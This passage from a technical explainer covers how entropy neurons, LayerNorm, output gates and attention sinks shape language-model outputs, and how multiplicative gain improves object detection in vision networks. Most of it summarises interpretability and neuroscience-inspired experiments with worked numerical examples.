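Other factors scale everything within one head equally but can differ between heads, so they can still change the direction of the heads' sum. Examples are the per-head normalisation in Qiu and colleagues' study and the scalar in Wang's lemma.

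### Temperature

At the end of the model, a last normalisation layer rescales the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into one logit per token in the vocabulary. Users can often set a temperature $T$, which divides every logit $z_i$ before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The arithmetic is the same as for attention scores, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give these probabilities:

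| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |

Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how widely a distribution is spread, so a confident prediction has low entropy. Temperature changes the entropy but not the ranking of the tokens, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. A model that always outputs its most probable token therefore writes the same text at every positive temperature.

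Copy suppression, by contrast, lowers the logit of a particular token. Lowering the first logit from 2 to 0.5 also reduces the first token's probability, but it makes the second token the most likely.

A model could benefit from adjusting its own temperature, since it should be more confident in some predictions than in others. Scaling the whole final residual stream doesn't change the temperature, because the last normalisation layer cancels the scaling. The model needs a component that makes the stream longer without adding to any logit.

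### Entropy neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that some neurons in the last feed-forward layer do this. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons there with large output weights but little apparent effect on the logits, and had named them entropy neurons. They were puzzling because training penalises large weights, which suggests that these weights serve a purpose.

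The explanation lies in the unembedding matrix, which maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits in GPT-2 Small. About a dozen of those dimensions have almost no effect on any logit, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

In a toy example, the representation is (3, 4, 0) and the unembedding matrix ignores the third component. An entropy neuron adds 12 to that component, which increases the length of the representation from 5 to 13. RMSNorm then rescales the vector to the standard length, leaving the first two components at 5/13, or about 38%, of the size they would have had without the neuron. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 therefore become 0.77, 0.38 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22.

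The neuron turns the representation by 67 degrees, a large distortion by the definition used so far. Yet it scales all the logits equally, because the distortion lies in a direction that doesn't affect the output.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, once letting the final LayerNorm respond to the change and once holding its divisor fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference to the effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the divisor fixed, so most of their effect depends on the rescaling. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 7B, removing them changed the entropy of the predictions considerably but seldom changed the top-ranked token.

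Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, an entropy neuron, slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents much larger losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss from that mistake.

The same neuron responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages, each twice in a row. During the second copy, induction heads can predict almost every token, and the neuron's activation rises. Holding it at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy by as much as 70%. When the researchers forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell substantially. Doing the same to two more induction heads brought it close to its level before the repetition began. So when text repeats in GPT-2 Small, an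 induction head raises the copied token's logit while this neuron shrinks all the logits.

Some neurons that regulate confidence affect different tokens by different amounts. Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One in Pythia 410M lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This moves the predictions closer to the overall token frequencies in the training text, because without the neuron the model would predict common tokens too often.

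### What happens without LayerNorm?

If entropy neurons work through the last normalisation layer, they should stop working when that layer no longer responds to the length of the representation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm of the GPT-2 models with a fixed number, training the model a little further after each replacement. In the finished models, doubling a representation (apart from its mean and the constant offsets) doubles what the next block reads.

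The models performed only slightly worse without LayerNorm. GPT-2 Medium's loss on held-out web text was 2.764, compared with 2.739 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. That is about 2.6% higher perplexity.

Removing three entropy neurons from the original GPT-2 Medium raised the loss, but removing them from the version without LayerNorm had no effect. This strongly supports the proposed mechanism, although the extra training alone weakened the neurons' effect in the copy that kept LayerNorm.

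The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the earlier value as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large to be caused only by the loss of the entropy neurons.

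Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 on one collection of texts, compared with 2.4 for the original model, while the median loss barely changed. The researchers attribute the difference to extreme overconfidence on a very small number of texts. Such overconfidence is possible because the divisor is fixed, so an unusually long representation produces unusually large logits.

Without LayerNorm to cancel uniform scaling, the models also had to control the length of their representations. In the versions of GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the first token's representation grew from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between roughly 300 and 500 throughout. The training included a penalty for uneven lengths, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without the penalty. The share of heads with an attention sink fell only from 55.3%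 to 45.3%, which is further evidence that sinks don't depend on extreme activations.

### Do entropy neurons ever change the answer?

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number can't change which token ranks first. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check how close entropy neurons come to scaling all logits equally. They gave models a false statement followed by its own beginning, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy", answer "France" from what it learned in training, or say something else. It always output its most probable token, so removing neurons that only scaled all logits equally would never change an answer.

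Some answers did change. In Phi-1.5, a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages. The model then switched to copying the false statement in 2.5% of the cases where it had previously given neither expected answer, compared with 0.3% when the researchers removed random sets of 12 other neurons. Llama 3 8B switched in 6.2% of such cases when the researchers did the same to its entropy neurons.

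Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The evidence is weaker in the cases that motivated the study, where a false statement in the context contradicts a fact the model learned in training. Of the answers Phi-1.5 had based on its training, only 0.4% switched to the copied answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. For Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, the overall share of changed answers was also within the range found with random sets of neurons.

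Treating these neurons as a temperature control is a good approximation, but any excess of changed answers shows that their effect isn't perfectly uniform. They probably write slightly outside the ignored directions, which can change the answer when two logits are nearly equal. Tighidet and colleagues also selected neurons without requiring large output weights, so some of theirs may differ from the ones Stolfo and colleagues studied.

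### Self-repair without a repairer

The same rescaling can make a head look less important than it is. Copy suppression and backup heads explain part of self-repair, but Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that it can occur even when no later component changes its output.

Let $S$ be the final normalisation layer's divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor afterwards. The head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit, calculated with the original divisor, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in that effect. If nothing but the divisor responds, the logit changes by

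$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 12 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head shortens the residual stream so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is +0.24 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.27 because the 2% change in the divisor offsets almost half of the head's contribution.

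Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream vector because the head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text shrank the normalisation layer's divisor for 90.66% of those tokens, and replacing it with zero shrank the divisor for all of them. Pythia's last attention and feed-forward blocks work in parallel, so only the normalisation layer could have adjusted to the change downstream. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been supporting that token.

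Rushing and Nanda found that, across several models, the normalisation layer compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, with the share for each token limited to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere their paper describes the same figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They regard the figure as a sign that this compensation is common rather than as a precise measurement.

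Rescaling all the logits equally can't make the correct token the top answer again. In the example, suppose a wrong token has a logit of 11.6 and the removed head didn't affect it directly. Without rescaling, removing the head would leave the correct token at 11.5, 0.1 below the wrong one. Rescaling raises them to 11.73 and 11.83, so the correct token regains part of its logit but is still lower. Measuring the difference between two logits avoids most of this apparent recovery, because the factor then multiplies only the difference.

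Many analyses estimate a head's effect by holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed, which omits the rescaling. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the effect of subtracting each head's output from the final residual stream. The average error was 49% of the average true effect in GPT-2 Small and, as follows from the algebra, zero in the version without LayerNorm.

### Does an output gate only shrink?

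The best output gates in Qiu and colleagues' study were mostly closed, so much of their effect is to shrink the output overall. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) asked in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* whether the gates also weaken the structure that attention sinks create more than they weaken everything else.

They treat the attention output as a table $Y$ with one row per token and one column per component. If many tokens attend to the same sink, their rows can all contain some multiple of the same vector. This shared pattern has the form

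$$Y_{\text{pattern}} = \sqrt{d}\; a\, s\, u^\top$$

where $u$ is the direction of the shared vector, $s$ lists how strongly each token takes part, $a$ is the pattern's strength and $d$ is the number of components. Both $u$ and $s$ have length 1. The pattern's energy, meaning the sum of its squared entries divided by $d$, is $a^2$. Kim and colleagues prove that the gate reduces it to

$$a^2 \alpha_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \sum_i s_i^2\, \lVert \Gamma_i u \rVert^2 \le 1$$

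Here $\Gamma_i u$ is the shared vector $u$ multiplied by the gate at token $i$. The retained share $\alpha_s$ is therefore a weighted average of the fraction of $u$'s squared length that each token's gate keeps. If two tokens carry 64% and 36% of a pattern, and their gates multiply $u$ by 0.1 and 0.5, the retained share is 0.64 × 0.01 + 0.36 × 0.25, or about 0.10.

The theorem applies to every pattern, whether or not a sink produced it. Scaling everything by 0.3 would also satisfy the theorem, with a retained share of 0.09 for every pattern. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish any preference for sinks.

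What distinguishes a selective gate is that a pattern weakens relative to its surroundings. Random matrix theory makes this precise for an idealised case in which the rest of the table is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ tokens, the pattern stands out from the noise only if

$$a^2 > \sigma^2 \sqrt{n/d}$$

A global factor shrinks the pattern and the noise equally, so a pattern that stood out before still does. Suppose there are 512 tokens and 2,048 components, $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $a^2$ is 2, well above the threshold of 0.5. A gate that keeps only 128 of the tokens lowers the threshold to 0.25. If those tokens carry a proportionate quarter of the pattern's energy, 0.5 remains and the pattern still stands out. If they carry only a tenth, 0.2 remains, which is below the threshold, and the pattern can no longer be distinguished from the noise. Learned gates also reshape the noise,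 so this calculation is only a guide to their effect.

### The averaged-gate control

Kim and colleagues used a publicly released Qwen model with about a billion parameters and a separate gate value for every component. They ran it on 16 texts of 512 tokens each and recorded each attention layer's output before and after the gate. They then ranked the 64 strongest patterns by how closely they matched the columns of attention weights belonging to sinks, and compared the top third with the bottom third.

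| What the gate retained | Closely matching sinks | Weakly matching sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw energy | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Standardised variance | 0.740 | 0.945 |
| Standardised variance, averaged gate | 0.957 | 0.990 |

The gate removes about 95% of the raw energy in both groups, which is equivalent to multiplying their lengths by roughly 0.21. The sink patterns keep a slightly larger share of their energy.

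For the second measure, the researchers standardised every component to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the tokens, both before and after the gate. This fixes the total variance, so the measure shows how each pattern's share changed. Scaling everything by a single factor would leave every share unchanged. With the learned gate, the sink patterns lost 26% of their standardised variance and the others lost 5.5%. The difference remained after they allowed for the patterns' initial strength.

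Kim and colleagues replaced all the gate values at each token with their mean. The gate then multiplied every component at a token equally, though it could still let more through at some tokens than at others. This shrank the gap between the two groups from 0.205 to 0.033, so by this measure about five sixths of the selectivity depends on scaling components differently.

The control seems to average the gate over a layer's entire output, which would remove differences between heads as well as differences within them. Averaging the gate separately for each head would show how much of the selectivity comes from turning whole heads up or down.

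Standardised variance also may not be the right measure. The output matrix acts on the raw values, where large components count for more, and the study doesn't show that the change in standardised variance affects the model's predictions. When the variance was measured without standardisation, the strongest pattern still lost part of its share under the learned gate, and the averaged gate again did not reproduce the overall flattening. This supports the broader claim that learned gates reshape the attention output, but the evidence that they single out sinks is weaker.

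The retention figures come from one model and 8,192 tokens, with no error ranges, but the researchers repeated other measurements on Pythia models that they trained with and without gates. In the models with 2.8 billion parameters, the strongest pattern was 24.2 times the noise threshold without gates and 15.5 times with them, a similar proportional fall to that in the 410-million-parameter models. Gates reduced the pattern's match with the sinks by only about 10%, compared with 34% in the smaller models. In most layers of the Qwen model, the gate also weakened the strongest pattern more than deleting the sink directions did, so it must act on other structure too.

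Another control suggests that a model without gates may have little sink pattern in its output for a gate to remove. Kim and colleagues shuffled the value vectors among the positions while keeping the attention weights. In the ungated Qwen model, this raised the strongest pattern's match with the sinks from 0.062 to 0.196 on the standardised measure. Idle sinks would produce this result, because an idle sink's own value is close to zero and shuffling usually replaces it with an ordinary one.

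### Gradients and sinks

During training, a gate also scales the error signal that travels back through it. The gradient reaching the value at a sink position $j$ is

$$\sum_t \alpha_{tj}\, \Gamma_t\, \delta_t$$

where $\alpha_{tj}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to the sink and $\delta_t$ is the gradient arriving at the gated output of token $t$. Many tokens attend to a sink, so many terms add up there. Gate values below 1 shrink each term, but a global factor would do that as well.

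A fairer comparison is the ratio of the first token's gradient to the average for other tokens, because scaling all gradients equally doesn't change this ratio. In the 410-million-parameter models, it was 25.4 without gates and 5.7 with them. Part of the decrease must come from the attention weights, because the first token received only 1.3% of the attention in the gated model, compared with 8.4% in the ungated one. But when Kim and colleagues set the gates of the trained Qwen model to 1 without changing its weights, the first token's gradient rose again relative to the others, so the gates also have a direct effect.

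In Qiu and colleagues' study, a gate with one value per head gave most of the improvement in text prediction, even though it scales all components within a head equally. Greater selectivity therefore doesn't necessarily make a model much better at predicting text.

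## In vision networks, does attention help by amplifying signals or by distorting them?

Language models learn their gates during training, so it is hard to separate the effect of a gate's selectivity from everything else that training changes. Researchers can test this effect more directly in image-recognition networks. They multiply chosen signals in a trained network by chosen factors and measure whether the network gets better at finding objects. The factors come from theories of attention in human and monkey brains.

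### Two models from neuroscience

Each neuron in the visual system responds most to certain features, such as upward or downward motion, and only to stimuli in one part of the visual field, called its receptive field. In the feature similarity gain model, which Treue and Martinez-Trujillo introduced, attention multiplies a neuron's response by a factor that depends on how well the neuron's preferences match what the animal is attending to. Attending to upward motion strengthens the responses of neurons that prefer upward motion and weakens the responses of those that prefer downward motion. This happens across the whole visual field, even if the task concerns only one spot. The model treats location as another feature, so attending to a place strengthens the responses of neurons whose receptive fields lie there.

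Reynolds and Heeger's normalisation model of attention (2009) adds competition between neurons. In this model, the visual system divides each neuron's response by the combined activity of many neurons. Suppose two neurons each respond at 10, and normalisation keeps their total at 20. If attention multiplies the first response by 1.5, the responses are 15 and 10 before normalisation and 12 and 8 after it. The second neuron loses a fifth of its response, although attention did not act on it directly. *Training Under Attentional Competition Produces Persistent Biases in Visual Appearance* (2026), a study of human perception, also describes normalisation-based accounts in which enhancing one location reduces the influence of its competitors. Softmax makes positions compete in a similar way.

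### Amplifying what the network is looking for

In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) built the feature similarity gain model into VGG-16, a convolutional network with 13 convolutional layers that was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of units that respond to the same pattern in different places.

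Lindsay and Miller first measured each feature map's tuning for 20 categories, such as padlocks and toasters. The tuning value $f_{kc}$ is the average response of map $k$ to pictures of category $c$, minus its average response to all the pictures, divided by the standard deviation of its responses. To make the network attend to category $c$, they multiplied every unit in map $k$ by

$$1 + \beta f_{kc}$$

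where $\beta$ is the strength of attention. With $\beta = 0.5$, a map with a tuning of 0.8 for padlocks gets a factor of 1.4, and a map with a tuning of −0.4 gets 0.8.

To make the network detect whether an image contained a given category, Lindsay and Miller replaced its last layer with a yes-or-no classifier for each category and trained the classifiers on ordinary photographs. They tested the classifiers on harder images, which either overlaid two photographs transparently or arranged four in a grid. Without attention, accuracy was 64.4% on the overlaid images and 55.6% on the grids, where guessing would give 50%. Applying the gain at the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 and 22.8 percentage points, to roughly 83% and 78%. These are best cases, because Lindsay and Miller used whichever strength of gain worked best for each category and layer.

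Multiplying the responses to strengthen the preferred maps and weaken the others generally worked better than adding to the responses or only strengthening the preferred maps.

### Why turning everything up doesn't help

Choosing the best attention strength might improve accuracy even if the tuning values were irrelevant. At the reviewers' request, Lindsay and Miller therefore added a control that scales every feature map by the same factor. Supplementary results in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system* show that this uniform scaling was not enough to produce the improvements.

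The network's structure explains why. VGG-16 has no normalisation layers to cancel a uniform factor $c$, and a ReLU passes on any positive factor unchanged. Leaving aside constant offsets, the factor therefore reaches the classifier intact from whichever layer it enters. The classifier answers "yes" when $w^\top x + b > 0$, where $x$ holds the features it reads. Multiplying $x$ by $c$ changes this condition to

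$$c\,w^\top x + b > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w^\top x > -\frac{b}{c}$$

If $b$ is −2, doubling every response lowers the threshold for $w^\top x$ from 2 to 1. The network then reports a padlock more often, but it is no better at distinguishing images with a padlock from those without one. A lower threshold can still raise accuracy if the old one was too strict, so the control was worth running. Lindsay and Miller also shifted the classifiers' thresholds directly. For the same rise in false alarms, this added fewer correct detections than selective gain at the last convolutional layer.

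In another control, reversing the sign of every tuning value kept the overall amount of modulation the same but applied it in the wrong direction. The network then detected fewer target objects, and its accuracy fell. The benefit therefore depends on which feature maps the gain amplifies.

Under the definitions used so far, this kind of amplification is a distortion. The factors differ between maps, so they turn the vector of feature-map responses towards the pattern typical of the attended category. This makes a faint padlock easier to detect, but it also makes the responses to an image without a padlock more like the responses to an image with one.

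Applying attention at modest strengths in the last convolutional layer raised correct detections much more than false alarms. At higher strengths, false alarms caught up and accuracy fell. In most of the human experiments that Lindsay and Miller used for comparison, telling people what to look for also increased both correct detections and false alarms.

The size of the gain is harder to compare with biology. Performance at the later layers peaked at a strength of about 0.75, which changed activity by an average of 28.5%. In one brain area that processes motion, attending to a neuron's preferred direction raised its activity by only about 7%. Lindsay and Miller note that zero attention in the model may be more like passive viewing than an ordinary experimental baseline. They estimate that a change of about 5% would reproduce the effect of a cue in the most similar human studies. Matching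 an experiment on monkeys took a change of about 12% in the model, but the recorded neurons changed by only 3.6%. When reviewers questioned these comparisons, Lindsay and Miller defended them as order-of-magnitude checks, which seems fair because the monkey figures differ by about a factor of three.

Attending to a place distorts the representation less than attending to a feature such as orientation. To attend to one quarter of an image, the researchers strengthened all the feature maps equally there and weakened them equally elsewhere, which preserves the pattern across feature maps at each position. When the task was to detect a striped pattern with a particular orientation in one quarter of an image, attending to the place separated images with the target from those without it more than attending to the orientation did. Attending to the orientation did more to lower the threshold for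 classifying an image as containing the target.

### Why early amplification gets lost

Tuning-based gain helped more in later layers, partly because a map's preference for a category poorly predicts its influence on the answer, especially in early layers. Lindsay and Miller used gradients to measure each map's influence on the network's tendency to choose the category. The correlation between tuning and influence was only about 0.2 in the early layers and rose to about 0.5 in the late ones. Even in the last four convolutional layers, some maps that strongly preferred a category had a negative influence on choosing it.

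Amplifying a unit that responds more strongly to a target can weaken a later unit's response to that target. Suppose an early unit A has a response of 3 to dogs and 2 to cats, while unit B has a response of 4 to dogs and 1 to cats. A later unit subtracts half of A from B and applies a ReLU, which gives 2.5 for dogs and 0 for cats. All three units respond more strongly to dogs. But if attention raises A's response by 50%, the later unit's response to a dog falls from 2.5 to 1.75, because A's connection to the later unit is negative.

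VGG-16 showed the same effect. When the researchers applied gain at one layer and recorded activity at later ones, the match between preference and gain faded. Feature maps that preferred the attended category often became less active than they were without attention. Gain at layer 2 seemed to raise and lower the activity of layer 12's maps about equally often, whatever they preferred.

This could also explain why applying gain at every layer at once worked no better than applying it at the best single layer, since changes at early layers can counteract those at later layers. But the researchers tested all layers together only with strengths a tenth as large as those for single layers. As the reviewers objected, other combinations of strengths might have worked better.

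Setting the gain by each feature map's influence instead of its preference worked significantly better at layers 5 to 8 for overlaid images and layers 5 to 9 for grids, but both methods reached the same peak in the final layers. Influence-based gain didn't follow the maps' preferences at the layer where it was applied, but by the last layers its effects looked like feature similarity gain. A recording from neurons in a late visual area therefore can't show which rule the brain followed at earlier stages.

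To find out, Lindsay and Miller propose recording the same neurons while an animal attends to one orientation in two different tasks. In one task, the animal would report whether that orientation is present. In the other, it would report the colour of the stripes that have that orientation. The feature similarity gain model predicts the same changes in neural activity in both tasks, whereas influence-based attention should produce different changes in each.

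### How gain distorts receptive fields

When an animal attends to a place, neurons with receptive fields there respond more strongly, an effect called gain. Receptive fields also tend to shift towards the place and shrink. Some neuroscientists have proposed that the shifting and shrinking improve perception, for example by giving the attended place a more detailed representation. Others have suggested that they are side effects of gain.

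Gain alone can both shift and shrink a unit's receptive field. Suppose a unit gives equal weight to two points, at positions 0 and 10, so its receptive field is centred at 5. If attention near position 10 multiplies the two inputs by 2 and 4, the centre moves to 6.7, and the field's spread (its standard deviation) falls from 5 to about 4.7. Multiplying both inputs by 4 would leave the centre and spread unchanged.

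In a living brain, the gain and the receptive-field changes occur together. Fox, Birman and colleagues (2023), in *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, separated them in CORnet-Z, a four-layer convolutional network modelled on the primate visual system. As in Lindsay and Miller's study, the network had to detect objects in grids of four photographs, using classifiers that had learned from single photographs. To attend to one photograph, Fox and colleagues multiplied the brightness of each pixel by

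$$1 + (G - 1)\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the photograph's centre, $G$ is the gain there and $\sigma$ is 56 pixels, a quarter of the grid's width. With $G = 4$, the factor is 4 at the centre, 2.8 at a distance of 56 pixels and 1.4 at 112.

The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network rates a random image containing the target above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A gain of 4 raised the median AUC from 0.71 to 0.80. Fox and colleagues chose this gain because it helped the network about as much as a cue to the target's location helped seven people doing the same task. With the cue, these people needed 38 milliseconds of viewing time instead of 155 to reach a set level of performance.

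The gain also made the network's receptive fields shift towards the attended photograph and shrink near it. Both effects grew from layer to layer, while the increase in the units' responses passed through the network unchanged.

### Isolating each change

Fox and colleagues then built versions of the network that reproduced one change at a time:

- To shift the receptive fields, they reconnected the first layer to different pixels, so that the fields in the fourth layer moved about as far as they had under the gain.
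- To change the sensitivity within each field, they strengthened the connections nearer the attended place and then rescaled them all to keep the unit's overall sensitivity the same.
- To change the size of the fields, they spread or narrowed the connections between the third and fourth layers.
- To raise the gain without distorting the fields, they multiplied the whole attended quarter by one factor, the average of the Gaussian gain there. They also processed the four quarters separately, so that no unit straddled a boundary between different gains.

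The results below are for a peak gain of 4 or the equivalent change in receptive fields. The last two rows come from a separate test, in which the researchers mapped how much the gain strengthened responses at each position of the network's final layer.

| Change to the network | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Gaussian gain on the pixels | 0.80 |
| Shifted receptive fields only | 0.71 |
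| Changed sensitivity within the fields only | 0.69 |
| Changed field sizes only | 0.69 |
| Flat gain on the attended quarter | 0.78 |
| No gain on the pixels, final layer multiplied by the gain map | 0.79 |
| Gaussian gain on the pixels, final layer divided by the gain map | 0.72 |

None of the receptive-field changes helped on its own. Multiplying the final layer by the gain map, with the receptive fields unchanged, recovered nearly all of the benefit, so gain was sufficient. Gain was also necessary, because dividing by the map removed nearly all of the benefit while leaving the receptive-field changes in place. The researchers attribute the remaining advantage of about 0.02 to those changes. The same pattern appeared when the network had to choose which of two grids contained the target at a given place, so the benefit wasn't just a greater tendency to answer "yes".

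The versions with altered receptive fields are weaker evidence than the multiplication and division tests. Rewiring a trained network can damage it, and Fox and colleagues blame this for the slight drops in performance. Such damage could hide a small benefit. The receptive-field changes also only roughly matched those produced by the gain. The researchers acknowledge that larger shifts might help, and that receptive-field changes may matter more in tasks such as judging an object's exact position.

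### Gain as a way of selecting

The gain works because the network mixes information from different places before producing its output. After the last convolutional layer, CORnet-Z averages each feature over all positions. If four photographs produce equally strong responses, each contributes 25% of the average. The flat version of the gain multiplies responses in the attended quarter by about 3.2, which raises that quarter's contribution to 3.2/6.2, or about 52%. This doesn't change the direction of the representation at any position in that quarter, but it turns the average towards the target. An attention head has a similar effect when it gives one position more weight.

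Fox and colleagues tested this by giving the classifiers only the part of the final layer that corresponds to the target's quarter. Performance improved without any gain, and adding the gain then did not improve it further. So in this network, a stronger signal helped only when it had to compete with distractors.

Whether attention amplifies or distorts signals depends on which representation one looks at. The gain helps by distorting the final average, while the receptive-field distortions that accompany it contribute little.

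### Turning a gain of 1.1 into 1.37

A gain of 4 is far larger than the gains of about 1.2 to 1.4 that researchers have measured in primate neurons. Fox and colleagues suggest that the brain can make do with less because it exaggerates differences between responses, which CORnet-Z does not do. They tested this in the first layer by raising each response $a_i$ to a power $\xi$ and rescaling the results so that their total stayed the same:

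$$b_i = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_j a_j^{\,\xi}}\; a_i^{\,\xi}$$

Suppose two units both respond at 10, and a gain of 1.1 raises the first response to 11. An exponent of $\xi = 3.8$ increases the ratio between them from 1.1 to $1.1^{3.8} \approx 1.44$. The rescaled responses are about 12.4 and 8.6, so the unattended unit ends up below its original level of 10, as the normalisation model predicts. In the network, Fox and colleagues measured an effective gain of 1.37, which is lower than 1.44, probably because 1.1 was the gain at the centre of the attended photograph and most units received less.

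If a second layer raised the ratio of 1.37 to the same power, the result would be about 3.3, not far from the 4 that the network needed. That calculation leaves out the mixing between layers, and the researchers measured only the effective gain, not whether a network with this kind of normalisation would detect objects better. They left the normalisation out of their main experiments because it would have required training a new network. The test makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that small gains are enough in the brain.

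### Networks that learn where to attend

Lindsay and Miller, like Fox and colleagues, imposed the gain from outside the network. Their experiments show how a given gain affects a network, but not how a network could learn to produce gain or whether it would learn the same kind. The networks also process each image in a single forward pass, without the feedback connections that are common in the brain.

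*ExGate*, an early step towards learned gain, trained separate gate constants for vehicles and animals on top of a small frozen network. Accuracy on greyscale images from ten classes rose from 44.9% to 50.0%, and the share of answers in the right category rose from 83.0% to 98.2%. But the gated network was told whether each image showed a vehicle or an animal. *ExGate* did not compare this method with ruling out answers in the wrong category, which would have raised the share in the right category to 100%.

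In *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention*, Hu and Jacobs (2025) trained one network to compute the gates for another. They froze a network that could classify single handwritten digits and gave it images with two or three digits. The gating network received a cue and set a gate between 0 and 1 for every unit in one layer of the frozen network.

| Cue | Accuracy without gates | Accuracy with gates |
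|---|---|---|
| Left or right, two digits | 39.67% | 93.62% |
| Left, middle or right, three digits | 24.79% | 89.44% |
| Digit from 0–4 or from 5–9, two digits | 34.96% | 90.52% |

The frozen network had no access to the cue, so even if it had read two digits perfectly, it could have named the right one only about half the time. Part of the improvement therefore comes from knowing which digit to report. In an example with two digits and a location cue, 15 of the 16 feature maps had open gates on the target's side and nearly closed ones on the other. The network had learned to select a place in much the same way across feature maps, as in the flat-gain experiment, although these gates could only suppress the distractor. With the cue about the digit's value, the gates looked more irregular but still suppressed the wrong digit. In that task the second network also saw the image, so it had to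 do part of the recognition itself.

In *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025) let a network learn from rewards when and where to attend. In each trial, the network saw a cue, a blank screen and then four striped patterns, one of which might rotate slightly. The cue marked one of the four places and indicated how likely any rotation was to occur there. The network earned a reward for reporting a rotation correctly, or for waiting until the end if there was none. It had an LSTM memory for each place, and the contents of these memories influenced its attention at the next step.

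The trained network favoured the cued place, much as monkeys and people do. When the cue signalled complete certainty, the network detected a 10-degree rotation in about 50% of trials at the cued place and about 15% at an uncued one. Its attention went to the cue, stayed there during the blank screen, spread out when the patterns appeared, and returned to the cued place just before a rotation was due.

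The researchers also changed the attention weights directly. Changes made at the moment of the rotation altered how often and how fast the network responded, but changes made during the cue had little effect. This is evidence that the learned weights affected the network's behaviour when it had to decide. The changes affected both how well it detected rotations and how readily it reported them.

Versions that learned from correct answers instead of rewards performed the task reasonably well without this kind of attention. They responded to rotations in much the same way whatever the cue had indicated. The cue's effect also depended on how memory influenced attention. In the main version, the memory's queries, keys and values multiplied those computed from the image. The effect was weaker when the network added them instead, and weaker still when it treated the memories as extra tokens. Morgan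 and colleagues summarise these comparisons in words such as "weak" and "moderate", so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

The advantage of multiplication is consistent with attention acting as gain, but it doesn't show that gain alone is enough. Multiplying the queries and keys changes which locations the network draws information from, while multiplying the values changes each component of that information. Training one version with only the queries and keys multiplied and another with only the values multiplied would separate the two effects.

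## What happens when chosen parts of a language model are amplified by hand?

Researchers have run similar experiments on trained language models. The aim is usually to change the model's output, rather than to improve detection of a target as in the vision networks. For example, researchers try to make a model follow an instruction, answer from what it learned in training rather than from a misleading text, or write in another language.

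### Four ways to intervene

The experimenter chooses a strength $c$ and applies it to one of four things:

| What changes | Formula | Can the direction change? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on a chosen position | $\alpha_i' = c\,\alpha_i$ after softmax, or $s_i' = s_i + \ln c$ before it | Yes, the head's output can turn |
| Output $o$ of a chosen head | $o' = c\,o$ | Not that of $o$, but the residual stream can turn |
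| Chosen activation $a$ | $a' = c\,a$ | Not that of $a$ if it is a whole vector, but whatever it feeds into can turn |
| Feature direction $v$ in the residual stream | $x' = x + c\,v$ | Yes, unless $v$ lies along $x$ |

A negative $c$ also reverses whatever it multiplies.

The two versions of the attention formula differ in whether the weights still sum to 1. For example, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and a strength of 5 on the second position, applying the change before softmax gives 0.34, 0.62 and 0.05, so the other positions lose weight. Applying it after softmax gives 0.67, 1.22 and 0.09, so the others keep their weight and the total rises to 1.98, which an ordinary softmax cannot produce. The head's output has the same direction in both cases, but it is 1.98 times as long in the second.

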